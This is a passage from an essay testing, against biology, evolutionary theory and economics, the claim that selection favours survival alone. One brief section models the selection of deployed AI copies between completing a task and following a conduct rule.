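The result holds only for an infinite population. With a million agents of each type and P = 0.8, the mixed type with φ = 0.8 typically shrinks to about 61% of its size each period and is nearly gone after 28 periods. After about 85 periods, the maximisers are more likely than the mixed type to have any survivors, because a long run in which A is always the right choice kills none of them but keeps shrinking the mixed type. By then, however, the maximisers' chance of having any survivors is less than one in a hundred million. Mixing therefore cannot keep a finite type from dying out unless its members also reproduce.

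Kuhle considers reproduction only briefly. Suppose one action is perfectly safe and another is risky but brings more offspring when it succeeds. Agents that maximise their probability of survival all take the safe action. They don't die out, but other types outbreed them until they make up a negligible part of the population, much as an ordinary type outgrows an immortal but childless one. Rational agents that wanted only to survive would therefore die out together in a world without a safe option and be outbred in a world with one.

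The maximisers would do better in some real situations. If an action became less rewarding as more agents chose it, as a fishing ground yields less per boat when too many boats arrive, agents that cared only for themselves would spread out across different actions. Kuhle deliberately excludes such crowding to isolate the effect of shared risk.

### When selection favours a coin toss

Four years earlier, in *The Origin of Behavior*, Brennan and Lo (2011) had included reproduction in a model of a similar choice between two actions. They start with individuals that, between them, follow every possible rule for choosing, and assume that offspring behave exactly as their parents did. Rules that lead to fewer descendants then disappear at an exponential rate, even if no individual understands why.

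In the simplest version, the environment rewards action A with probability p and action B otherwise, in the same way for everyone in a generation. An individual that chose the rewarded action leaves m offspring, and one that chose the other leaves none. If a share f of a type chooses A, the logarithm of its long-run growth rate is

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

This is largest when p / f = (1 − p) / (1 − f), which means f = p. If the environment rewards A 80% of the time, selection favours the type that chooses A 80% of the time. Psychologists call this probability matching, and it has puzzled them because a person who wants to guess right as often as possible should choose A every time.

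Similarly, the best germination fraction for Cohen's seeds approaches 50%, the frequency of good years, when a good year brings very many seeds. It is a little lower in the example above because dormant seeds also survive good years.

Brennan and Lo propose that the same process explains several other traits, including risk aversion and loss aversion, in organisms from ants to people. That is a lot for one model to explain, and people may match probabilities for other reasons, such as looking for a pattern in a random sequence. Robson and Robalino describe a more specific test. In laboratory experiments that Oprea and Robalino published in 2024, people treated a risk they shared with the others present differently from a risk that was theirs alone, and the evidence supports the prediction that they dislike the shared risk more. The experiments cannot show that selection on ancestral populations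 produced this difference.

### Copies of an artificial agent

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies the 2011 model to artificial agents. The lineage is a population of copies of one agent, such as the deployed instances of a model. In each generation, all the copies face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, as when an assistant has to decide whether to send someone a sensitive document. Users reward one of the two actions, and the operator copies the instances that took it and discards the rest.

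If users reward completing the task in 80% of generations, a copy that always completes it succeeds 80% of the time. But a lineage of only such copies dies out the first time users reward good conduct instead, which happens after five generations on average. The fastest-growing lineage has 80% of its copies pursue the task and 20% pursue good conduct, although a copy then succeeds only 68% of the time on average. Always pursuing the task is best for the lineage only in a test environment that never rewards anything else.

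If users never reward completing the task, the fastest-growing lineage never completes it. If half of the risk is specific to each copy rather than common to all, the best share of copies on the task rises from 80% to 88%, and if none of the risk is common, it rises to 100%. These percentages are illustrations, because in the model a copy's reward depends entirely on one choice and the lineage is infinitely large. Brennan and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks, but they say these do not establish that the same mechanisms govern deployed language models.

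Even so, the model bears on the claim that selection favours survival alone. Selection here acts on what the copies do, and it favours whatever behaviour gets them copied in their environment. A copy that withheld the document because it cared about the privacy of the person concerned would multiply just as well as one that withheld it in order to be copied.

### Could the lineage be the survival-maximiser?

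Someone who believes that selection favours survival alone can reply that in these examples the lineage maximises its survival, even though the individual seed does not, and that dormant seeds protect the lineage in case the others die. This explains why neither extreme works in Cohen's model, and why a plant's seeds should behave differently even when they are genetically alike.

It is still an inaccurate description of what selection favours. In the simplest version of Brennan and Lo's model, with m = 2 and p = 0.8, suppose a lineage of 200 members always sends exactly half of them each way. In every generation 100 members succeed and leave two offspring each, so the lineage always stays at 200. If survival were all that mattered, no strategy could do better. Yet a lineage that sends 80% of its members the way that usually succeeds multiplies by 1.6 in most generations and by 0.4 in the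 rest, which gives a long-run growth rate of 1.21. After 50 generations it is typically about 15,000 times its original size. If the two lineages had to share limited space, the growing one would displace the one that splits evenly.

A defender of the survival-only view can reply that a safe lineage must grow to survive, because it would die out if it lost its space. That is often true in a crowded world. But selection then favours growth, and survival follows only to the extent that growth secures it.

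Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, found by simulation that a higher geometric-mean fitness, or long-run growth rate, does not always give a population a better chance of survival, even without competitors. They compared populations of 100 individuals that all had the same long-run growth rate of about 0.775 but differed in how much their growth varied between generations. After the first 15 generations, the most variable population had the best chance of still existing. In another comparison, a bet-hedging strategy survived more often than a specialist for about 30 generations, but after 40 the specialist survived more often, although the bet-hedger had the higher long-run growth rate throughout. All of these populations were shrinking towards extinction, and the later differences were so small that Okabe and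 colleagues needed a million simulated runs to confirm them. They still regard the geometric mean as a useful guide, but their results mean that a goal of maximising a lineage's chance of survival must specify a length of time.

The same is true of Cohen's seeds. Suppose a lineage consists of a single seed. If the seed stays dormant, the lineage has a 10% chance of ending within a year. If the seed has a 45% chance of germinating, that risk rises to 28%. Dormancy therefore maximises the lineage's chance of surviving the next year, but staying dormant every year guarantees its extinction.

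The reply also requires members of the lineage to accept worse individual odds. Suppose the agents in the 80% example can reason, and each wants the lineage to survive. If each chooses the action more likely to succeed, they all choose A, and the lineage ends the first time B is the action that succeeds. Kuhle remarks that rational players have no incentive to randomise individually, whatever their aim. That is too strong for agents who want the lineage to survive, because they could all adopt a rule such as choosing A with probability 0.8. But an agent whose draw came up B would have to follow the rule even though switching to A would raise its chance of success from 20% to 80%. If every such agent switched, none would choose B, and the lineage would lose its protection.

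Seeds manage this easily because they can't be tempted to do otherwise. In a reasoning species, the members who drew B would have to go through with it knowing that it would kill them four times out of five. An agent that valued its own survival above everything else would not do that.

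## Lineages that replace their features: what exactly would be surviving

An agent trying to keep its lineage alive would need a way to tell whether the lineage still existed. This is easy over a few decades, because the descendants of a desert annual are still desert annuals, but much harder over a hundred million years. Whales descend from four-legged land animals and birds from dinosaurs, and whether the old lineages have "survived" depends on whether one counts descendants or lasting features.

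"Maximise the survival of X" defines a utility function only once somebody specifies X. Suppose that in ten million years the only living descendants of humans are small burrowing animals. An agent that assigns a utility of 1 to the survival of humanity and 0 to its end has to assign a utility to this outcome before it can compare a plan that leads to it with a plan that leaves no descendants.

Selection replaces one variant with another, so a lineage that lasts for a very long time has usually lost many of the features that first distinguished it. This often makes it unclear what exactly has survived. Even horseshoe crabs, which look much like fossils from hundreds of millions of years ago, have kept accumulating changes in their DNA.

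### Ten replacements

Suppose a lineage of small aquatic animals grazes on algae and has ten features, each made up of a gene and the body part it builds. One gene at a time, a new version appears and replaces the old one because its bearers multiply faster. The first four new versions have a different DNA sequence but build the same part as before. The other six build a different part, and the eighth of the ten gives the animals jaws, so they switch from grazing to hunting.

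| What counts as surviving | Stage 0 | Stage 5 | Stage 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic sequence | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Bodily form | 100% | 90% | 40% |
| Descent | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ecological role | 100% | 100% | 0% |

At stage 10, one observer can say that the lineage has survived completely and another can say that nothing is left of it, even though they agree about every fact.

An agent would act differently depending on which row it valued. If it valued the genetic sequence, it would resist all ten replacements, including the four that leave the body unchanged. If it valued bodily form, it would start resisting at the fifth. If it valued the ecological role, it would resist only the jaw replacement, and would be just as satisfied if an unrelated species took over the grazing. If it valued descent, it would have no reason to resist any of them.

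Refusing replacements can leave a type far outnumbered. If each replacement raises the growth rate by 1%, a type that has accepted all ten multiplies about 10.5% faster per generation than one that has refused them all. The ratio between the two types reaches 21,000 after 100 generations. A single 1% advantage would take 1,000 generations to produce that ratio.

Requiring only that each stage resemble the one before doesn't avoid the need to choose a row, because it limits how fast the lineage changes but not what it changes into. Each stage here shares nine of its ten genes with the previous stage, so the lineage passes a 90% test at all ten steps and still ends up with none of its original genes.

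### Too strict or too loose

If the thing meant to survive is defined strictly, as a whole genome or a bodily form, for example, selection preserves it only until a fitter variant replaces it. An agent that maximised the survival of such a thing would therefore be trying to stop the process that supposedly produced the agent.

Some genetic sequences do last for billions of years. Parts of the genes for the ribosome, which builds proteins in every cell, are still recognisably similar in bacteria and people because most changes to them do damage. These sequences are the best real candidates for a strict X that survives. But an agent that valued only their survival would have no reason to prefer its children to the bacteria in its gut, and it could do almost nothing to endanger them.

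DNA may have replaced an earlier genetic material. The Scottish chemist Graham Cairns-Smith argued from the 1960s onwards that clay crystals were the first things to evolve by natural selection. In his account, growing crystals copied the irregularities in their structure, and some irregularities helped crystals to spread. Some clays then began to make organic molecules that were useful to them. One kind of molecule could copy itself, and it gradually took over carrying inherited information until the clay was no longer needed. Cairns-Smith called this a genetic takeover.

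The hypothesis is speculative. Nobody has shown that clay crystals evolve in this way, and most researchers on the origin of life favour RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, as the first genetic material. But their account also includes a takeover, because DNA later replaced RNA as the store of genetic information. If either account is right, Dawkins's "DNA survival" describes what selection has preserved since the last takeover. An observer before that takeover who reasoned as Dawkins did would have concluded that life maximises the survival of clay, or of RNA.

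X could be defined loosely enough to cover all these changes, for example as "some living thing" or "something that the lineage gave rise to", but the second definition would include almost anything that lasts. Limestone consists largely of the shells of dead sea creatures, so those creatures would count as still surviving. If X must be alive, an ordinary animal can do almost nothing to change the probability that life on Earth continues. An agent that valued only the continuation of life would therefore be indifferent between most of its options. It could spend its days listening to music with almost no effect on what it values, so it would not be the efficient competitor that the survival-only claim predicts.

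### Descent as the middle answer

Defining survival by descent seems like a good compromise, because it allows every feature to change but excludes an unrelated species that does the same job. What survives would then be a clade, which is an ancestor and all its descendants. Arthur (2026) points out in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that a clade is by definition still the same clade however fast it varies.

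That definition also puts no condition on what the descendants are like. A contagious cancer of dogs consists of cells descended from a single dog that lived thousands of years ago, and it now spreads between other dogs as a parasite. If descent from cell to cell is enough, that dog's line has survived very well. An agent that would not regard this as survival has to add a condition, perhaps that the descendants be whole animals, and so must again choose which features have to last.

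In species that reproduce sexually, lines of descent also merge. A person has two parents, four grandparents and, 30 generations back, about a billion places in the family tree, more than the number of people alive at the time. The same ancestors must therefore fill many places, and different people's trees overlap heavily. If a person alive today still has descendants in several thousand years, most other people whose lines have lasted will probably share those descendants. An agent that cared only about its own line continuing would therefore want nearly the same thing as one that cared about the whole population continuing, and Williams argued that selection does not produce adaptations for the population's survival.

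Lines also branch, and the agent must decide how to weight the branches. Suppose it can choose between three futures.

| Future | Chance of any descendants | Expected number of descendants | Expected number of branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One branch of 1,000, certain to last | 100% | 1,000 | 1 |
| Two branches of 500, each with an independent 90% chance | 99% | 900 | 1.8 |
| One branch of 100,000 with a 10% chance | 10% | 10,000 | 0.1 |

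Each future is best on one of the three measures. An agent that wants at least one descendant to exist should choose the certain branch, but it would be indifferent between a thriving civilisation and one dormant spore if both were equally safe. Counting descendants favours the long shot and also favours making descendants tiny, since a field can hold far more microbes than cows. Counting branches favours the split, but it requires a rule for how different two groups must be to count as two branches.

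*Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* (Hermida and Okasha, 2025) uses an example, to make a different point, in which grey squirrels forage better than red squirrels and drive them to extinction. Both kinds descend from a common ancestor. The extinction would not be bad for an agent that wanted only the ancestor's line to continue, but an agent that valued the number of surviving branches would lose half of what it valued.

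The weights could also depend on how much each branch resembles the original. But if a branch that has replaced all ten features gets a weight of zero, the agent is again trying to preserve features. If it gets full weight, any descendant counts fully, however different it is. A weight in between also gives a valid utility function, but selection doesn't determine what that weight should be.

### The nitrogen cycle

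Some biologists and philosophers have suggested that selection can preserve things other than lines of descent. The standard example is the nitrogen cycle. Some microbes turn nitrogen gas from the air into ammonium, which living things can use. Others turn ammonium into nitrate, and still others turn nitrate back into gas. Arthur reports that the modern cycle has persisted for around 2.7 billion years, although the species that carry out each step have changed considerably.

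A species that performs a step in a cycle such as the nitrogen cycle need not descend from the species that performed it before. According to *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, different groups of microbes do the same job at many steps in such cycles, often because of lateral gene transfer, in which a gene passes between organisms that are not parent and offspring. If survival is judged by ecological role, the nitrogen cycle has a better record than any animal, even though the microbes that carry it out are not a single lineage.

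The Canadian molecular biologist Ford Doolittle has built a theory on cases like this. He was an early critic of James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth habitable, and he now tries to reconcile it with Darwin. In his theory, "It's the song, not the singer(s)", the song is a pattern of interaction that lasts by drawing in organisms that perform it (Doolittle 2025, *Darwinizing Gaia*). For example, where there is nitrate, a microbe that can live by turning it into gas will do well, so such microbes arrive or evolve, and the nitrogen cycle continues. The pattern has no offspring, but each generation of microbes re-forms it.

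Selection can favour one pattern over another only if the two can be told apart. *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants for their distinct effects* (Boyle, Moody and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is hard even in a very simple model. In it, four species of microbe convert an imaginary nutrient between three forms. One recycling route uses species A and B, and another uses C, D and B. Because both routes need B, they can be described equally well as two cycles or as one cycle with a detour. Boyle and colleagues regard the choice as arbitrary if it depends only on what happens inside the cycles.

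The choice becomes less arbitrary if the cycles have different effects on the outside world. By-products of A and B slowly use up a reservoir of some chemical. When it runs out, the climate changes abruptly and suppresses species C. The route through C and D then collapses, and the route through A and B replaces it. In one pair of simulations, this happened when the climate system ran 10 times more slowly than the biology, but not when it ran 20 times more slowly. A cycle's success can therefore depend on a delay unrelated to how well its microbes function.

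Even among the losing microbes, selection within each species can strongly favour the individuals that perform the reaction, until the change of climate wipes them out. Selection never favours the genes in one route over those in the other. When the winning cycle takes over, the average level of the nutrient falls, which Boyle and colleagues compare to a tragedy of the commons. So the pattern that persists is not necessarily the one that supports the most life.

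Even if Doolittle is right that selection favours persistent patterns, the nitrogen cycle has no mind and so can't value its own survival. A denitrifying microbe gets energy from nitrate whether or not the cycle will last another billion years. At most, the cycle behaves as if it were maximising its survival, and an observer can judge whether it does only after deciding which changes it can undergo and still count as the same cycle.

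### Selection without a population

Doolittle also applies the idea to clades, which do not reproduce and can only last or die out. The last universal common ancestor (LUCA), from which every known living thing descends, was already a fairly sophisticated cell, so Doolittle infers that it had competitors whose descendants have all disappeared. He thinks LUCA's clade outlasted theirs partly because of properties of the clade as a whole. For instance, its members shared a genetic code, which made it easier for them to acquire useful genes from one another.

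He explains how such a property could spread using the example of a chemostat, a vessel in which a population of cells keeps growing at a constant density. Suppose a mutation makes the best growth temperature vary from cell to cell. While the vessel stays at one temperature, the mutation is a disadvantage because some cells will be badly suited to that temperature. But if the temperature fluctuates, a clone with varied members will outlast a uniform one, much as a crop of seeds in which some stay dormant outlasts one in which they all germinate.

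To accommodate clades, Doolittle would extend Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Types could differ in how long they persist as well as how much they reproduce, and identity over time would replace heritability. To apply the theory, one must then already know what makes a later thing the same as an earlier one, which the ten-feature example leaves open. Definition settles this for clades but not for songs.

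Hermida and Okasha accept more of this than critics of Gaia usually do. They agree that selection can act on things that neither reproduce nor compete. If some members of a potentially immortal population acquire changes that help them last, they will make up a growing share of the survivors. But Hermida and Okasha insist that selection requires a population whose members differ. The Earth has only one biosphere, so selection has no variation to act on, and LUCA's rivals died out too early for their extinction to explain most of the traits that Gaia theory is about.

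Hermida and Okasha borrow an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober to explain why this matters. All the children in a class are unusually good at music. Perhaps each child had years of training, which would explain why these children are musical when they might not have been. Or perhaps the school admits only children who pass a difficult exam, which would explain why the class contains these children and not others. Darwin's theory gives the second kind of explanation. If one biosphere survives a series of crises and ends up more stable, the explanation is of the first kind, so Hermida and Okasha don't count it as natural selection.

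They add that nobody could tell selection from luck with a single case. If a biased coin is tossed only once and lands heads, no observation can show whether the bias or chance was responsible. In the same way, a biosphere might acquire a trait that makes it more durable but last for some other reason.

Arthur replies in effect that a single thing can accumulate adaptations under three conditions: its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and the variation is slow enough that earlier gains are not constantly lost. He illustrates this with a single lock that has 23 lettered wheels and does not reproduce. Someone who spun all the wheels once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to hit the right combination. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the expected time is about ten minutes, even if the wheels have to be solved one after another.

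His real example is Pando, a quaking aspen in Utah that covers about 40 hectares. Its thousands of trunks grow from one root system. New trunks come up within 30 or 40 metres of old ones, and trunks in good soil last longer, so patches of good soil fill up and the grove gradually comes to fit its ground. This would not happen if new trunks could come up anywhere, because nothing would keep the replacements for dead trunks nearby.

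Arthur distinguishes this from sieving. When granite weathers, the feldspar and mica dissolve and the quartz remains, but the quartz hasn't become any more durable. Yet his conditions are so easy to meet that they cover both the training of a neural network and the growth of an aspen, and he concedes that "perhaps too many processes" fit the description.

Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, are more cautious. They use persistence to describe things like tumours and communities of microbes, which form repeatedly without being the offspring of earlier ones. They see this as an additional way of describing such systems, not a new cause of evolution. Several configurations must exist side by side for comparison, which rules out the biosphere, although their own table of frameworks lists Gaia as an example. They also warn against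 equating persistence with heritability, since a biofilm can last for a month without passing anything on.

Which of these processes we call Darwinian matters little to the claim that selection favours survival alone. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, say the label matters little for Gaia too. They also call selection by survival "(almost) a tautological observation", since it means that surviving things have properties that enable them to survive. It becomes informative only if the surviving things also change. This weakens the broadest form of the survival-only claim. If that claim means that lasting things are good at lasting, it is also true of quartz and supports no conclusion about love or curiosity.

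The most persistent state of a system can differ from the one with the most organisms. Arthur discusses a simple model planet on which black daisies absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings. With no white daisies to cool the planet, the black ones warm it past the temperature at which they grow best, until the heat stops them from spreading. The planet then stays in that state, which is the most persistent one available, although it would have the most daisies at a lower temperature.

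### Do lineages get better at lasting?

If selection favoured survival above all, one might expect old lineages to be better at surviving than young ones. The American palaeontologist Leigh Van Valen published the best-known evidence on this in 1973. For each of many groups of organisms, he plotted on a logarithmic scale how many genera or families had lasted to a given age. The plot is a straight line if the probability of extinction is the same at every age, and it flattens out if older genera or families are less likely to go extinct.

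*The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010), a blog post about the paper, counts six and a half pages of these plots. Most of the lines were close to straight. *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, Van Valen's follow-up from the end of the 1970s, restates the finding that in all or almost all groups whose members live in similar ways, the probability of extinction has been constant within the error of the data. The probability differs between groups. If it is 5% per million years, a genus has about a 60% chance of lasting another ten million years, whether it is two million or forty million years old.

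Van Valen proposed that lineages improve constantly but that their rivals, predators and parasites do too, so each lineage has to keep evolving just to stay where it is. He named this idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. On this account, an old genus would easily survive longer than its ancestors did if it faced only the enemies they faced.

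Later work on his methods showed that the result cannot be exactly right at every level. A genus dies out only when its last species does. Suppose every species has a 20% chance of extinction in a given period, independently of the others. A genus with one species then has a 20% chance of disappearing, and a genus with three has a 0.8% chance. New genera start with a single species, and older ones tend to have more. So if the risk is constant for species, it should fall with age for genera, and the line for genera should flatten.

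Extinction risk may also have changed over geological time, which is separate from how it changes with the age of a particular genus. *Decline in extinction rates* notes wide agreement that the average extinction rate of genera and families appears to have fallen during the Phanerozoic, roughly the last 540 million years. The paper finds that the cumulative number of extinctions rises with the logarithm of time. The extinction rate is the slope of that curve, so it roughly halves whenever the elapsed time doubles.

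The fall in the average extinction rate could mean that living things have become better at lasting, but it could also come from sieving, in which fragile lineages die out and durable ones remain. Suppose half of all genera have a 10% chance of extinction per million years, the other half have a 1% chance, and no genus ever changes. The average rate starts at 5.5%. After 50 million years, nearly all the fragile genera are extinct and the average is about 1.1%. An increase in the number of species per genus would also lower the rate, without any species becoming safer. The fall alone therefore does not show that selection has made lineages more durable.

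In 1984 William Cooper proposed defining the fitness of a type as its expected time to extinction, which is the average time it would last across all possible futures. If the risk of extinction is constant at 5% per million years, the expected time is 20 million years at any age, so on Van Valen's data fitness in this sense does not rise as a genus gets older.

Cooper's measure gives a sensible ranking in some cases where a simple count of offspring does not. Among Cohen's desert seeds, the type that always germinates has the highest average number of offspring, but its expected survival time is only two years. The last of a million seeds that never germinate is expected to die after a little under 140 years, and a type that germinates 45% of its seeds has a good chance of lasting indefinitely.

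Expected time to extinction works less well for comparing types that can all grow. If there is any chance that a type will never die out, its expected time to extinction is infinite, so all such types tie. A type that germinates 30% of its seeds would tie with the 45% type, although the 45% type multiplies about 4% faster each year in the long run and would displace it once space ran short. In a world of limited size, every expected time is finite, but the ranking then depends on how much room there is and what else is using it.

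Because expected time to extinction is an average, it can also favour a reckless gamble. A type that is certain to last 1,000 generations has half the fitness of a type that has a 99% chance of dying out at once and a 1% chance of lasting 200,000. An agent that maximised expected time to extinction would choose the gamble for its lineage, which would almost always die out at once. Cooper's definition also still requires someone to decide what counts as extinction. In the example of the grazing animals, the original type is extinct at stage 10 if judged by genetic sequence, but flourishing if judged by descent.

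### One history, many objectives

Katja Grace, who studies the future of artificial intelligence, avoids choosing among these things by taking the broadest possible X. *Have we really forsaken natural selection* responds to the claim that humans have failed at natural selection by having far fewer children than they could. Grace argues that genes have no special status in selection, which in its general form favours whatever tends to exist, including ideas that stick in the mind, tools that are easy to copy and rocks at the bottom of mountains. By that standard humanity may be doing astonishingly well, since it has a decent chance of spreading to other stars and lasting for a very long time.

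One commenter replied by listing objectives that would all have produced the evolutionary history seen so far. Evolution might have been optimising the number of future copies of genes in DNA molecules, in DNA or accurate simulations of it, or in anything that works like DNA, whatever its chemistry. It might have been optimising the existence and spread of "things" in general, and the list could go on for ever. Up to now, a high score on one of these objectives has mostly meant a high score on the others. If people moved their genes to another chemical, uploaded themselves into computers or left the future to AI systems that shared their values, some of the objectives would score very high and others would score zero.

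The reply is right that we can't identify a single X from the past. Every record of what has survived fits indefinitely many descriptions, and an agent facing a new choice needs to know which one to apply. Grace could answer that she was describing a force in the world, not advising an agent. But then her description is hard to use against non-survival values, because it is broad enough to include a song that people have sung for centuries as something that has been good at existing.

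Another commenter called her view group selectionism rephrased as "existence". That is unfair to the general idea, which covers rocks and single genes as well as groups, but it is a reasonable objection to her main example, the spread of humanity to other stars. Spreading would benefit the species, but it doesn't follow that selection shaped humans to do it just because selection produced them.

In a video essay that takes its title from Dawkins, Tim Tyler gives a different answer to Dawkins's question of what a divine engineer was maximising. He proposes that it was the production of entropy. Living things take in concentrated, usable energy, live on it, and give it off as waste heat. On this account, trees grow tall to reach the sunlight first and degrade it. Tyler notes that the Earth, because of its living things, turns sunlight into heat more effectively than the moon does. The American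 scientist Alfred Lotka had made a similar suggestion in 1922.

He prefers entropy production to DNA survival because it explains roughly the same facts and many others, including flames and the growth of crystals. He supports this with the expected utility theorem, which he takes to show that a system that seems to maximise two quantities must really be maximising a single quantity. But the theorem shows only that if an agent's choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways, some utility function describes them. We can't use it to choose between two quantities that have risen together, because that requires a case where one rises and the other doesn't.

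For example, a full forest might contain two kinds of tree that capture the same amount of sunlight. One kind turns a tenth of its sugar straight into heat, and the other uses that tenth to make seeds. The first produces entropy at least as fast as the second, but the second leaves more descendants and will replace it. Tyler allows that living things, unlike flames, store energy for later, so he could say that they maximise entropy over a longer period. But since the forest is full, the extra seeds don't lead to more captured sunlight later, so entropy production still doesn't predict which tree wins.

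Tyler also has to specify his own X, which means saying whose entropy counts and over what period. He mentions other candidates for a universal maximand, such as the principle of least action in physics, but sets them aside for later. If he were right, selection would favour survival only as a means of turning usable energy into heat. An animal that survived by using as little energy as possible, as a hibernating dormouse does, would be doing badly by that measure.

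## Investors, firms and players of games: selection among explicit goals

Tyler and Dawkins start from living things and work back to a quantity that life might be maximising. Economists instead define agents with different utility functions, let them compete, and calculate which remain. The agents maximise these functions by assumption, so nobody has to infer what they value, and economists can prove whether competition leaves only one goal.

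### The market selection argument

Economists usually assume that firms maximise profit. Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 defended this assumption with an argument that resembles Darwin's. Firms whose decisions happen to bring in the highest returns can expand, whether their owners calculate carefully or follow a habit. Firms that keep losing money can continue only if somebody supplies more. After enough competition, the remaining firms should behave as if they were maximising profit.

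Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, note that Alchian was more sceptical than Friedman. Alchian thought that a firm only had to do better than its rivals, much as Williams later said of genes. Friedman predicted that firms would behave as if they were maximising profit, not survival. He assumed that the firms that aim for the highest profits are also the ones that last.

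### Patient investors with accurate beliefs

The American economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley examined the same argument for investors. In their first model, published in 1992, every investor saved the same share of wealth. An investor with accurate beliefs who maximised the expected logarithm of wealth took over the market, because that goal gives the highest long-run growth rate, the same quantity that determined the outcome for the desert seeds. Investors with equally accurate beliefs but other attitudes to risk could lose out. This model does support convergence on a single utility function, but one that values wealth rather than survival.

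The convergence disappears if investors can choose how much to save. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that in complete markets an investor's survival then depends only on its beliefs and discount factor. The discount factor, β, measures patience. An investor with β = 0.95 gives next year's utility 95% of the weight of this year's. Attitudes to risk don't affect survival, because differences in saving eventually make up for any returns lost because of those attitudes.

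A conference paper by the same economists, *The Market Organism* (2006), combines patience and accuracy in one number for the case where each period's outcome is independent of the others. If the true probabilities of the possible outcomes are p₁, p₂ and so on, and an investor's estimates of them are q₁, q₂ and so on, then its survival index is

log β − [p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + …].

The part in brackets is zero if the estimates are exactly right and grows as they get worse. An investor whose index is lower than another investor's vanishes, meaning its consumption shrinks towards zero.

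Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely. Ann knows this, but Ben thinks that 60% of years are wet. If their utility is the logarithm of consumption, they divide their investments between wet and dry years in proportion to their estimates. Each wet year therefore multiplies Ben's wealth relative to Ann's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each dry year multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If they are equally patient and start with the same wealth, Ben has 13% as much as Ann after 50 wet years and 50 dry ones.

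Suppose that Ben is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.98 to Ann's 0.95. His relative wealth grows by an extra 3% a year, which more than offsets his bad bets. His index is −0.041 and hers is −0.051, so Ann vanishes even though she was right about the weather. Market prices then come to match Ben's mistaken estimate.

This is a case of convergence. Competition drives out impatience and error, and Ben too would vanish if an even more patient investor with the same beliefs arrived. The theorem therefore supports one part of the survival-only argument, the claim that early spending hurts the chances of survival.

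But it leaves the rest of the utility function free, apart from some technical conditions. The model's single good could be opera tickets as well as bread. Investors together consume all of it every year, whoever owns it, so patience affects how much each investor consumes but not the total. An investor who never consumed anything would count as having vanished. Patience need not be selfish either, as Carl Shulman has argued about altruists who save to help people in the distant future.

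The theorem also requires that total wealth stay bounded, or at least not grow too fast. Suppose two investors have accurate beliefs and equal patience in an economy that grows forever. The value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to consumption for the first investor, and to the cube of consumption for the second. In a complete market, the second investor's consumption is then proportional to the cube root of the first's. When the first consumes a thousand times as much as at the start, the second consumes only ten times as much. The second's share keeps shrinking, and the first ends up with nearly everything because of the shape of its utility function.

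Complete markets are a demanding condition too, because they require enough assets for people to bet on every possible outcome separately. Blume and Easley found that when markets are incomplete, the shape of the utility function can affect survival, and investors with accurate beliefs may no longer have an advantage. For example, an investor who is too optimistic about the only available asset might save more as a result and outlast one who judges it correctly.

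### Firms that pay out too much to last

Unlike the investors in these models, firms can go bankrupt. Dutta and Radner model a firm whose capital reserve rises and falls with its random earnings. The firm fails when the reserve reaches zero. Its owners can withdraw money at any time, and its profit is the expected value of these withdrawals, with later ones discounted at the rate of interest.

In the simplest case, the firm earns m a year on average with a variance of s, starts with a reserve of y, and pays out a constant w a year. If w is less than m, the probability that it never fails is

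1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s).

Suppose a firm starts with 10 million dollars and earns 1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of 2 million, so s = 4 when the units are millions. The interest rate is 5%.

| Policy | Chance of lasting for ever | Expected present value of payouts |
|---|---|---|
| Pay out nothing | 99.3% | 0 |
| Pay out 0.8 million a year | 63% | 14.2 million |
| Pay out everything above 8.4 million | 0% | 21.6 million |

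The last policy maximises profit. A larger reserve protects future payouts, but each extra dollar adds less protection than the one before. Above 8.4 million, the extra protection is worth less than a dollar paid out today, so the firm pays out the excess. Because the reserve never rises above this ceiling, there is always some chance that a run of losses will use it up, and eventually one does. In this example the firm lasts about 120 years on average. Dutta and Radner prove that a profit-maximising firm's expected lifetime is finite however much capital it starts with.

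The firm can also choose how much risk to take. When its reserve is almost gone, a profit-maximising firm behaves as if it cared only about survival. When the reserve is at its ceiling, the firm chooses the highest average earnings available, even if their variance is high. Survival has only instrumental value for such a firm, and that value falls as the reserve grows.

Investors will sometimes finance a firm that pays out less than it could, which weakens one possible defence of Friedman. Dutta and Radner find that investors would always refuse such a firm only if they could demand the highest return that any firm is able to offer. If some firms are much more productive than others, a productive firm can attract investors without maximising profit. For example, the firm that pays out 0.8 million a year offers investors payouts worth 14.2 million in return for 10 million. After a long time,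 most of the surviving firms are therefore not profit maximisers, even if new firms keep entering the market.

However, the result does not favour survival-maximisers. The policy with the best chance of survival is never to pay anything out, and nobody who wanted a return would put money into such a firm. The firms that last have owners who take less than the profit-maximising amount but enough to satisfy investors, and many different goals would lead owners to do this.

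Dutta and Radner count surviving firms and do not let the owners of a profitable firm use their payouts to found new firms. If owners could do this, a type of firm that always failed eventually might still multiply, as annual plants do. In the example, the profit-maximising firm's payouts are worth more than twice its starting capital. The model also excludes rescues by new investors, and takeovers might change the results.

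### Hoarding in the laboratory

In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Oprea (2014) gave people a similar decision. Each subject watched a cash reserve that moved randomly in nearly continuous time and chose when to withdraw money from it. Withdrawing more aggressively raised the risk of bankruptcy.

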